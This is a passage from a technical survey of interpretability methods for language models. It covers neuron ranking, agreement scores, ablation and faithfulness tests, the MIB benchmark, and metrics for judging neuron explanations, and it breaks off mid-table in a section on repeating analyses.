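The methods Fan and colleagues added to the comparison show the same effect. MeanSelect, which they present as an example of a new method, is the Probeless score divided by a neuron's range, and it overlaps with Probeless more than with any other method. Yet they treat its NeuronVote of 0.40 to 0.48 on BERT as grounds for confidence in it. The choice of voters also affects whether Probeless or LCA scores higher. Across 15 groups of voters, LCA scored higher with only three, all of which included the L1 probe. With the L1 probe as the only voter, LCA scored 0.516 and Probeless 0.449.

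Probeless still leads after correcting for this. Its average overlap with just the IoU method, the L2 probe and the Gaussian probe is 0.22, compared with 0.18 for LCA and 0.17 for the L1 probe. Probeless therefore seems to be the most typical of the six methods, at least on these data.

Agreement scores measure how typical a method's ranking is, not whether it is correct, so a method that finds good neurons the others miss will score badly. A method also gets no credit for picking near-copies of the others' neurons. The Gaussian probe, which, unlike most of the others, ranks near-copies of its top neurons low, comes last in Fan and colleagues' comparison. Yet in Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, a linear classifier using few neurons did better with neurons taken from the Gaussian probe's ranking than with neurons from its own.

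Fan and colleagues connect the Gaussian probe's low score to Antverg and Belinkov's finding that the probe memorises words. But Antverg and Belinkov describe memorisation as a trait of the classifier, not of the neuron ranking, so their finding gives little reason to distrust the probe's ranking.

Voting also works best when the methods make independent errors. If five methods each judged a neuron correctly 60% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 68% of the time, but only 60% if they always made the same errors. All six methods use the same activations and labels, so a faulty labelling rule, such as one that marks every word ending in "-ing" as a gerund, can lead them all to agree on the wrong concept.

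Fan and colleagues acknowledge two of these problems: the bloc, which they call a lobby, and the new method that selects different neurons. They reply that comparisons should include many theoretically different methods, that the pairwise results will reveal a bloc, and that a method that selects entirely different neurons is "more theoretical than practical".

The pairwise results do help, and a table like the one above is more informative than either summary score. Adding methods helps only if the new ones make different errors, and it cannot correct a fault in the shared labels. The last part of the reply is the weakest, because a method does not need to select entirely different neurons to be penalized. Every neuron it does not share lowers its score. The L2 probe already comes close to the case they dismiss, since its neurons are the best by classifier accuracy but its agreement score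 is one of the lowest.

The earlier version of Fan and colleagues' paper includes a caveat, missing from the published version, that the scores measure only how compatible a ranking is with the others, not how good it is. This is the more defensible interpretation of the scores.

A stricter baseline than randomly chosen neurons is the overlap between the two methods when both are run on the same shuffled labels. Neurons with a large spread of activations tend to show large accidental differences of means, so raw Probeless and a strongly penalised probe may agree well above chance even when the labels mean nothing. If two methods share 50 of their top 100 neurons on the real labels and 45 on the shuffled ones, most of their agreement has little to do with the concept. If they share only 14 on the shuffled labels, the agreement almost certainly comes from the real labels, though those labels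 may still describe spelling rather than grammar.

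## Testing a ranking by changing the neurons

A classifier can predict tense from neurons that the rest of the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses the top-ranked neurons, researchers change those neurons' activations during a forward pass and check how the output changes.

1. Rank the neurons on one set of sentences, and use the same set to compute any averages the intervention needs.
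2. On new sentences, change the top $k$ neurons and let the later layers compute the output from the changed activations.
3. Count how often the intended change occurs, such as "published" turning into "publishes".
4. Count all the other changes. If "published" turns into "and", the intervention has destroyed more than tense.
5. Repeat with random neurons and with neurons from the bottom of the ranking.

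Without step 4, the ranking whose top neurons do the most damage when removed would score best. Removing a neuron that every later layer depends on will change the tense of many outputs, along with much else.

### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness

A set of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if ablating the set makes the behaviour disappear. It is sufficient if the behaviour remains when a researcher ablates all the other neurons under study. Two neurons are each sufficient but not necessary if either alone is enough to produce the past tense, and each necessary but not sufficient if the model produces it only with both.

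Faithfulness turns sufficiency into a number. Let $M$ be an output quantity such as a logit difference. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the faithfulness of a set $S$ as

$$f(S) = \frac{M(S) - M(\varnothing)}{M(\text{model}) - M(\varnothing)}$$

Here $M(S)$ is the value when only $S$ keeps its original activations, and $M(\varnothing)$ is the value when everything is ablated. If the logit difference is 4 in the intact model and 0 with everything ablated, a set that gives a logit difference of 3 has a faithfulness of 0.75.

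The score can also exceed 1. If the ablated neurons mostly opposed the right answer, removing them might raise the logit difference to 6, for a faithfulness of 1.5. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a set of sparse-autoencoder features on one kind of ambiguous sentence, and 0.23 on the same kind of sentence in Gemma-2-2b. Both scores are far from 1, so neither set reproduces its model's behaviour, though a reader who assumes that higher is better could mistake 3.48 for a success.

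### What to put in place of an activation

Suppose a neuron averages 5.2 on past-tense verbs and 4.8 on present-tense verbs, with an overall mean of 5. Its activation on "published" is 5.2.

| Replacement | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 5.2 |
| Mean | 5 | 0.2 |
| Activation on "publishes" | 4.8 | 0.4 |

The neuron encodes tense only in the difference between 4.8 and 5.2. Zeroing the neuron removes this information but also removes the constant of about 5, which causes the same problem as zeroing neurons inside a probe. Setting the neuron to its mean removes only the information. Setting it to the counterfactual value replaces the information, giving later layers the signal for a present-tense verb.

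The choice between setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its mean matters less if the neuron is close to zero on most tokens, since its mean is then usually close to zero too. But if a neuron is 0 on half of tokens and 10 on the other half, its mean is 5, a value that later layers never normally receive. Mueller and colleagues use counterfactual values for this reason. Even so, combining some neurons' activations from one sentence with the rest from another can produce a vector that no real sentence would produce.

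The counterfactual sentence also determines what the experiment tests. Replacing activations on "published" with those on "publishes" tests tense, while using those on "table" tests nearly every difference between the two words.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) measured how much such choices affect published results. It re-evaluated a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections, for indirect object identification. In this task, a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Faithfulness was substantially higher when the researchers ablated the connections outside the circuit than when they ablated the components outside it. Faithfulness was lower with replacement values from another prompt than with mean values, though the difference was statistically significant only when components were ablated.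 It also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean.

The last two results have a simple explanation. If a neuron's activations have variance $\sigma^2$, replacing one with an average over $n$ other prompts moves it by an average squared distance of

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

Replacing a neuron's activation with its value from one other prompt produces an expected squared change of $2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the activation's variance across prompts. Using a mean over many prompts produces only about half that change. The larger change leaves less of the behaviour intact, so two studies that both report "mean ablation" can get different scores for the same neurons if one computed its means from 10 prompts and the other from 10,000.

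### Shifting words to another gender

Antverg and Belinkov tested their three rankings on English, Spanish and French by changing neurons in M-BERT. They did not mask any words, so the intact model only had to reproduce each word of its input. They computed the means on the training set and changed the neurons of every test-set word that had the attribute.

An intervention succeeds if the predicted word keeps the lemma, or dictionary form, and changes the attribute. When the target is tense, turning "makes" into "made" is a success, while turning it into "prepared" is only an error. Antverg and Belinkov report both the share of all predictions that are successes and the overall error rate. Subtracting the first from the second measures the damage, meaning the errors that are not successes.

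In most configurations, setting about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2 to zero did not raise the error rate, and neither did zeroing 200 to 300 neurons in layers 7 and 12. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and". Once 600 to 700 neurons were zeroed, it often predicted meaningless punctuation. In some configurations, zeroing the bottom of a ranking worked better than zeroing the top.

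The second intervention shifts each neuron from the mean $\mu_v$ of the word's current value towards the mean $\mu_{v'}$ of the other value:

$$z'(n) = z(n) + \alpha_n\left(\mu_{v'}(n) - \mu_v(n)\right)$$

The coefficient $\alpha_n$ is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 after trying values from 1 to 12 on a development set. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons made 49% of predictions wrong. Of all predictions, 37% kept the lemma and changed gender, and 12% were wrong in other ways. Zeroing the same 50 neurons made only 1% of predictions wrong, and none of these kept the lemma and changed gender.

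The shift shows that later layers respond to these neurons, although someone who had tried only zeroing would have concluded that the model doesn't use them for gender. Both results make sense if many other neurons also carry information about gender. Those neurons can still supply it when the 50 are zeroed, but shifting the 50 introduces contrary information.

The two interventions also differ in size. If a neuron averages 1 on masculine words and −1 on feminine words, zeroing moves it from 1 to 0, while a shift at full strength moves it to −15, a value it may never take in ordinary text. Shifts with low coefficients rarely succeeded, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the model can respond to these neurons than that it relies on them at their normal values.

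The intervention itself is a bigger problem for comparing the methods. In M-BERT, Probeless had the highest success rate in 19 of the 24 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and the linear probe did in the other five. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses. But the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to its difference of means, which is also its Probeless score when the attribute has two values. With equal coefficients, the top 50 Probeless neurons move at least as far in total as any other 50. Part of Probeless's lead may therefore come from larger changes to the activations, which would also help explain its higher error rate.

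A fairer test would scale the shifts so that each method's neurons move the same total distance. The existing results contain some evidence that distance isn't the only factor. For English tense, the linear probe beat Probeless in all three layers of M-BERT, though it needed about twice as many neurons. In XLM-R, Probeless was ahead of both other methods in only 11 of the 24 combinations, the linear probe led in eight, and the two tied in five.

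The distinction between encoded and used information still holds despite these objections. Neurons that help a classifier predict a property evidently don't always have a large effect on the model. Antverg and Belinkov's Gaussian ranking did well in the classifier test with few neurons but did worse than the linear ranking in most of these interventions. For Spanish gender in layer 12, the Gaussian ranking reached a success rate of 16% with 110 neurons, while Probeless reached 35% with 60.

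### Small groups of neurons in Llama

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) applied intervention tests on a much larger scale. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five most important MLP neurons in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using the absolute value of activation times gradient at the final token. They then grouped neurons that were often important on the same prompts, without choosing a concept first. Each group, which they call a community, has at most 128 neurons.

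They tested the groups on a further ten million prompts. The tests measure the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities before the intervention, $p$, and after it, $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if the output probabilities don't change. If the model is initially certain of a token, a divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability falls to about 82%, and 0.7 means that it falls to about 50%. A group of neurons explains a prompt if it passes three tests.

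| Test | MLP neurons set to zero | Required divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All neurons in the group's layers | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All neurons in those layers except the group | At most 0.2 |

The last two tests leave "always on" neurons unchanged. These are neurons that rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. Layer necessity is included because any group would pass the sufficiency test in layers that contribute nothing to the prediction. The researchers may also test a group in only some of its layers.

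One group contains six neurons in six layers that make the word after "an" start with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested it on 8,000 prompts ending in "an", which they chose without checking whether the group had passed on them. Zeroing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. On one prompt, "Diagnostic services play an", the top prediction changed from "essential" to "crucial". Zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect.

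Zeroing all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers except the six and four "always on" neurons gave a median divergence of only 0.053. Zeroing the six as well raised it to 3.15. Zeroing the six alone gave a higher divergence, 4.99, so the other neurons in those layers may make words like "crucial" more likely when the six are missing.

These six neurons also show why ablating one neuron at a time can mislead. The researchers tested all 64 subsets of the six on 100 prompts, keeping the other neurons in those layers zeroed except for the "always on" ones.

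| Neurons kept from the group | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except neuron 11888 in layer 14 and neuron 3846 in layer 5 | 0.65 |
| Only neuron 11888 in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 recovers most of the behaviour by itself, yet removing it from the full group changes almost nothing. Ablating one neuron at a time would give all six a score near zero, as with the interchangeable neurons in the earlier saturation example. A group that copies words from earlier in the prompt is less redundant, and removing a single neuron from it raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Someone testing a ranking should therefore remove top-k sets of several sizes, and also keep each set while removing the rest.

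Groups of at most 128 neurons explained 10.3% of the test prompts in at least one layer, and 3.3% in at least twelve layers. These figures depend on the thresholds, and failing to find a group does not show that none exists. The tests also cover only the final token, so they miss neurons that act earlier in the prompt.

KL divergence also doesn't distinguish an intended change from damage, which matters when the goal is to find neurons for a concept. Changing "published" to "publishes" can produce the same divergence as changing it to "and". A test of tense neurons would have to add something like Antverg and Belinkov's lemma check, or measure the divergence on prompts where tense should not matter.

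### Do intervention tests favour gradient scores?

Before relying on activation times gradient, Shilov and colleagues checked it against neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had identified as performing addition. The 40 top-scoring neurons in the layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for numerical addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays. Forty random neurons would include fewer than one known neuron on average. This is strong agreement, but the reference set came from another interpretability method, so it is not independent ground truth.

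They also repeated the search for groups with eight different scores, using one million prompts. The table gives the share of 852,263 prompts explained by up to 10,000 groups.

| Score used to select neurons | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's log-probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient for the actual next token | 8.88% |
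| Activation × gradient for the margin between the top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91% |

For the shuffled baseline, the researchers took groups found with the first score and swapped neurons between them within each layer. This control is stricter than using random neurons because it keeps the group sizes and uses neurons that are often important. Groups based on activation alone did no better than these shuffled groups.

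The winning score, activation times gradient (first in the table), has an advantage, though, because it estimates what the necessity test measures. Both the score and the test concern the final token and compare a neuron's activation with zero. When the model is nearly certain of a token, the KL divergence is almost exactly the drop in that token's log-probability, and activation times gradient is the linear estimate of this drop. A linear probe's ranking similarly suits a linear classifier.

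The test is fair if a researcher wants neurons whose removal changes the next token. A score that predicts the effect of removal should do best on it, and the test confirms that those predictions are useful. The result does not show that gradient-based scores are better for finding neurons related to a concept such as tense. None of the eight scores used concept labels, so the low figures for activation alone are weak evidence about Probeless or IoU, which do use them.

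The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) offers a more direct look at this bias. It evaluates circuits by replacing everything outside them with counterfactual activations. Mueller and colleagues used attribution patching to score connections with three kinds of replacement value: counterfactual activations, means, and "optimal" constants trained to disrupt the model as little as possible. The first two columns below give the distance from the intact model's behaviour on indirect object identification, so lower is better. The last column gives the AUROC for telling a known circuit's connections from all others in a small model trained to contain that circuit, so higher is better.

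| Replacement used for scoring | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | not tested | 0.77 |

Counterfactual scores do clearly best when the evaluation also uses counterfactual values, as Mueller and colleagues expected. They come last, by a small margin, when the rankings are checked against an answer key. Results from one small model are weak evidence for preferring means, but they show that a large lead in an intervention test can disappear when the evaluation no longer matches the scoring. A comparison of neuron rankings should therefore use at least two kinds of replacement, including one that none of the methods used for scoring.

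### How the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark works

MIB provides fixed prompts, counterfactuals and metrics, so researchers don't have to design their own tests for each new method. Its main tasks are indirect object identification, one- and two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and ARC, a set of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, plus the small model with the known circuit. Researchers develop methods on public data and submit their results for evaluation on a private test set. For indirect object identification, the private set uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data.

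The first of its two tracks, circuit localization, tests methods for finding which components and connections matter for a task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a submission can be one file of importance scores for each model and task, or nine files that list the members of circuits of different sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. Including a component counts as including all its outgoing connections, and including one of the 768 entries of its output counts as including 1/768 of them.

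Two scores summarise faithfulness $f$ over circuit size $k$, measured as a share of all connections:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher for circuits that do better on the task, even if they outperform the intact model. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is lower for circuits that match the model more closely, and 0 is best. A method with faithfulness values of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 at three equally weighted circuit sizes has a CPR of 1.0 and a CMD of 0.33. A method that matches the model at every size also has a CPR of 1.0, but its CMD is 0.

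Small circuits have little influence on either score, because the integral weights each range of circuit sizes by the share of connections it spans. Half of the score comes from circuits with more than half of the connections. A method that recovered nothing with 1% of the connections and everything from 2% upwards would still have a CMD of about 0.014, close to the best published results. For neuron rankings, the range below 1% is often the most interesting, since 1% of a Llama layer's MLP neurons is already 143 neurons. Publishing the whole faithfulness curve with a logarithmic size axis is better.

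The second track, causal variable localization, is closer to the search for concept neurons. The task is to find where a model stores an intermediate result, such as the carried 1 in an addition. For 17 + 25, the model should answer 42. If a researcher replaces only the stored carry with the one from 30 + 47, which is 0, the answer should become 32. The main score is the share of such replacements that produce the expected answer. This track adds RAVEL, a set of prompts about the country, continent and language of cities.

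A submission to this track consists of a function that converts a vector of activations into features, the function's inverse, and a list of the features that hold the variable. A top-k set of output dimensions fits this format if the function leaves the vector unchanged. But MIB has no task for tense, and its "neurons" are entries of hidden vectors such as layer outputs, so a ranking of the units inside an MLP would need a separate test.

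Mueller and colleagues used the track to compare neurons with features from public sparse autoencoders, training a mask to pick the best subset of each. They also tested distributed alignment search, which learns new directions in activation space for each variable, and a baseline that replaces the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of Llama-3.1's answers that were as expected, averaged over layers.

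| Variable | Learned directions | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer (ARC, easy questions) | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Carried 1 in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |

Across all 16 combinations of model and variable with results for both, neurons had a higher average than autoencoder features. At the best layer, autoencoder features scored higher in three combinations, by one point each. Neurons are therefore a reasonable starting point for locating a known variable. The advantage of learned directions suggests that many variables are spread over several neurons in specific proportions, and a list of neurons cannot represent those proportions.

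### The 2025 shared task

The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop held a competition on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track, and one team entered two in the variable track. Arad and colleagues report improvements in both tracks, but the best circuit method depended on the metric.

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averaged the scores of four circuit methods. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, the combination reached a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. One set of circuits cannot produce both numbers, because $|1 - f|$ is never smaller than $f - 1$, so a CPR of 2.43 implies a CMD of at least 1.43. The two results must come from different selections of connections, presumably one that favours positive scores and one that uses absolute values. Anyone reusing such a result needs to know which selection produced it.

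Arad and colleagues present all their results as coming from the private test set, but their figures for the strongest baseline, attribution patching with integrated gradients, match those that Mondorf and colleagues list for the public set. On the private set, Mondorf and colleagues report an average CMD of 0.03 for both this baseline and their own combination. The combination's apparent lead on this metric thus seems to come from comparing two different test sets. It still leads on CPR, at 1.83 against 1.59. Mondorf and colleagues add that they could not precisely reproduce the published baselines on the public set, even though the benchmark fixes the data and the metrics.

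The leaderboard stayed open after the competition, and in 2026 Arora, Acharya and colleagues reported first place in the circuit track for Matryoshka attribution.

In the variable track, the two entries added nonlinear functions to distributed alignment search. They raised the average score for a city's continent in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 83% in one case and 84% in the other. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function can find a variable that the model does not contain, much as a flexible probe can memorise labels. This is less of a risk with a list of neurons, because the method learns only which neurons to include, but a search over thousands of neurons can still fit a small training set by chance.

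## Checking the metric that matches neurons to concepts

Researchers can use classifiers, overlap counts and interventions to test a finished ranking of neurons. They can also test the formula that produced the ranking. Most work of this kind comes from the reverse task, in which researchers start with a neuron and measure how well a description such as "past-tense verbs" fits it.

Both tasks can use the same table of scores, with a row for each neuron and a column for each concept. Describing neuron 12 means finding the highest score in its row, while ranking neurons for past tense means sorting the past-tense column. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, write the first task as

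$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c}\; \text{sim}(f, c)$$

where $f$ is the neuron, $c$ is a concept, and sim is any measure of how well they match. A ranking keeps $c$ fixed and sorts the neurons by sim.

The two tasks also share formulas. The formula that Fan and colleagues print for Probeless is identical to mean activation difference, a metric used in studies of neuron descriptions. Both tasks also use IoU. NeuroX's IoU function actually computes average precision, so it corresponds to a version of AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. A weakness found in a formula in one task may therefore affect the other task.

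### The "pets" neuron

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) expresses the evaluations from 19 studies in a common framework called NeuronEval. Each evaluation applies a function, called a metric, to two lists. One list contains the neuron's activation on each input, and the other contains each input's concept label or the probability that the concept is present. For example, one evaluation may use people's judgments of whether a neuron's most active images show dogs, and another may compare activations with an annotated dataset. In this framework, these two evaluations differ mainly in their metric and the source of their labels.

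For example, suppose a neuron is active only on pets, and the data are pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the neuron's active pictures that fit the description. Precision is the share of pictures fitting the description on which the neuron is active. (Some studies swap the two names, because they treat the activation as a prediction of the concept and not the other way round.)

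| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Cat | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

For a neuron that responds to pets, recall is the same for "pet" as for "animal", which is too broad, and precision is the same for "pet" as for "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU scores "pet" above all the others. In a common evaluation, people look at the images that most activate a neuron and judge whether a description fits them. This measures only recall, so it cannot detect a description that is too broad.

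### Deleting and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues base a test on each of these two errors, and both tests work for any metric. The missing-labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra-labels test adds positive labels to randomly chosen other inputs until the concept has about twice as many, which makes it too broad. If the original description was right, both changes should lower the score.

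In a worked example that is not from their paper, a neuron has an activation of 1 on the 100 tokens that carry a concept and 0 on the other 900.

| Metric | Correct labels | 50 labels deleted | 100 labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Mean difference | 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Deleting half the labels lowers IoU to 0.5 but lowers the mean difference only from 1 to about 0.95. The 50 tokens that lose their label join 900 others and barely raise that group's average.

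Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics on eight sets of real units, six from image models and two from the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. They counted how often each metric's score fell by more than 0.001 on a 0-to-1 scale. They also simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. A metric passes if its score falls in more than 90% of cases in each test, both on average for the real units and in the simulation.

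The table gives the percentage of real units whose score fell. One version of AUC (the area under the ROC curve) uses the labels to predict whether the neuron is active, and the other uses the activation to predict the label.

| Metric | Missing labels, all sets | Extra labels, all sets | Missing labels, GPT-2 small | Extra labels, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 100 |
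| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 99.3 | 97.5 | 100 |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 99.5 | 91.2 | 98.3 |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 100 |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 100 |
| Recall | 98.7 | 0 | 98.1 | 0 |
| AUC, labels predict activation | 95.0 | 59.2 | 93.9 | 43.8 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8 | 60.3 | 69.3 | 48.0 |
| Mean difference | 59.8 | 99.3 | 49.7 | 100 |
| AUC, activation predicts label | 52.8 | 100 | 34.1 | 100 |
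| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | 47.2 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | 1.5 | 16.6 |

Only the first five metrics pass both tests. The first version of AUC, recall, and correlation with top-and-random sampling mainly fail the extra-labels test, so they are too lenient towards broad descriptions. Mean difference, the second version of AUC, and precision fail the missing-labels test, so they are too lenient towards narrow descriptions. Accuracy fails both tests because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor carry the concept. Its estimate also settled fastest in simulations by Yan and colleagues, so a stable score is not necessarily informative.

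The average precision that NeuroX computes passes on real units but fails in a simulation where half the inputs have the concept. Doubling the labels in that simulation marks every input as having the concept, so precision is always 1.

Errors in real descriptions do not come from randomly missing labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier with narrower and broader categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Correlation still passed both tests, with at least 99.6% in each, and mean difference still failed the missing-labels test, with 52%.

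The language-model results are narrower in scope because the tests used GPT-2's outputs for the 500 most common tokens as units and included no neurons from a language model's hidden layers.

### Why rare concepts cause the failures

Correlation and mean difference are closely related. If a share $p$ of inputs carries the concept and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activation, then

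$$\text{correlation} = \frac{\mu_C - \mu_{\hat{C}}}{\sigma}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

For an ideal neuron and a rare concept, deleting half the labels hardly changes the mean difference, but it halves $p$, so the correlation drops to about 71% of its original value. In the simulation, the mean difference passes the missing-labels test for concepts that cover at least 1% of inputs, but at 0.1% its score drops by only 0.0003.

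Top-and-random sampling fails because it examines too few ordinary inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues computed correlation on 25 of the most active inputs and 25 random ones. If a concept covers 1% of inputs and the test adds as many false labels as there are true ones, each random input has about a 1% chance of having a false label. In 78% of samples, none of the 25 random inputs has one, so the score cannot drop. That leaves about 22% of samples where it can, which matches the simulation, where the score fell in 22.6% of cases.

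Researchers oversample active inputs because labelling everything is expensive. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that measuring one correlation on a full image dataset would cost about $600 in crowd work. They sample the most informative images more often, then weight each answer to correct for the uneven sampling. This method reduced the number of labels about 30-fold without the bias of top-and-random sampling.

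### What carries over to ranking neurons

These results seem to conflict with the consensus scores. Probeless uses a difference of means, which fails the missing-labels test, yet it agreed most with the other methods in Fan and colleagues' comparison. IoU passes both tests but agreed much less with the other methods.

A ranking compares neurons for a fixed concept, unlike the label tests, which compare concepts for a fixed neuron. In a ranking, $p$ is the same for every neuron, so correlation and mean difference can order neurons differently only because of $\sigma$. Standardising each neuron's activations removes this difference, so the failure of mean difference does not count against standardised Probeless. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) ranks 24,576 sparse-autoencoder features for a fixed label by Cohen's $d$, a similar score. In its usual form, Cohen's $d$ divides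 the difference of means by the spread within the two groups, which gives the same order as correlation.

The objection does apply to raw Probeless in a different form, where the concept is fixed and a neuron is too broad for it. In the worked example, if the concept is the 50 tokens that kept their label, a neuron with an activation of 1 on exactly those tokens has a mean difference of 1. The original neuron, which is active on twice as many tokens, has a mean difference of 0.95. This ranks the two neurons correctly, but the order reverses if the broad neuron's activations are just 6% larger. Their correlations with the concept are 1 and 0.69 whatever the scale of the activations.

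A second experiment by Oikarinen and colleagues supports this. They scored every pairing of an image classifier's output units with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored highest, where 1 is the best result. With 1,000 equally common classes, mean difference and IoU both reached 0.999. When they added 400 broader categories and units for them, mean difference dropped to 0.19, while IoU reached 0.88 and correlation 0.94. A unit for a broad category probably scores almost as high on one of its subclasses as the subclass's own unit does.

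The consensus scores may not reveal this weakness, because several methods could agree on a neuron that is too broad. Broad neurons would be hard to detect if Fan and colleagues used the probes' balanced samples for Probeless and IoU too. In a sample of the 50 concept tokens and 50 random others, the broad neuron is active on only two or three of the others on average, so mean difference, correlation and IoU all come to about 0.95.

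A researcher can avoid this by computing correlation or IoU on text where the concept occurs at its natural frequency, or by using present-tense verbs as the negatives for past tense.

Cosine similarity passes the label tests, but it depends on a neuron's average activation, which differs between neurons. This flaw also directly affects rankings. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a bird classifier's concept units, cosine similarity's result in the pairing experiment dropped from 0.90 to 0.04, while the other metrics' results did not change. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the mean first.

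### Passing is necessary, not sufficient

Oikarinen and colleagues present the label tests as a minimum requirement. A pass means the score usually moves in the right direction, possibly by very little.

In the missing-labels test, IoU fell in 93.6% of cases on average, but in only 57% on the output units of a scene classifier. A strict activation threshold would explain this. If a neuron passes the threshold on only 5 of a concept's 100 tokens, and on no other tokens, its IoU is 0.05. Removing half the labels lowers it only to about 2.5/52.5, or 0.048. IoU then behaves like recall, which fails the test. The usual threshold at the top 0.5% of activations can therefore remove IoU's advantage for common concepts such as nouns.

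The results for hidden neurons in image models also favour IoU. These neurons had no known concept, so the researchers treated the concept with the highest IoU as the correct one.

Independent work confirms that the choice of metric can change which method ranks first. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons in image models by generating pictures of candidate concepts and measuring each neuron's average activation on them. On two models trained to recognise scenes, LINE scores higher than an earlier method, Describe-and-Dissect, on AUC and mean difference. Its correlation is lower, at 0.051 compared with 0.064 on one model and 0.036 compared with 0.057 on the other. LINE selects descriptions using a score similar to AUC and mean difference. All four correlations are small and vary widely between neurons, so they are weak evidence that the earlier method is better.

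Studies that use generated pictures usually count ordinary images as negatives, although some of these images contain the concept. A metric that fails the missing-labels test barely changes when labels are missing, so these studies have a reason to choose one. Such a metric is also useful for ranking neurons with a word list that covers only some past-tense verbs.

Recent studies still use different metrics. *NeuronScope* (2026) scores descriptions by correlation on held-out data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses AUC on up to 50 active and 50 random inactive examples. It also adds harder negatives, on which a similar feature is active, and these make overly broad descriptions easier to catch. *SAE-Audit* (2026) starts with a concept and looks for a matching feature, as a neuron ranking does. For each of 167 attributes of clinical trials, it picks the best feature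 on half of the trials and computes F1 on the other half, so a lucky match doesn't inflate the score. The average F1 was 0.399.

The label tests also cannot detect faults in the examples used for scoring. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines evaluations in which a language model judges whether marked tokens fit a description. In one stored evaluation of a GPT-2 feature, a rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked gets almost every item right without using the description. Scoring shuffled descriptions as well is a useful check. On excerpts without this position cue, the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

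## Repeating the analysis and reporting its uncertainty

Each neuron ranking comes from one sample of text, one random seed and one set of analysis choices. If another sample would have put different neurons at the top, a difference between two methods may be noise. The only way to find out is to repeat the analysis with other samples, seeds and choices.

| Repetition | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
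|---|---|---|
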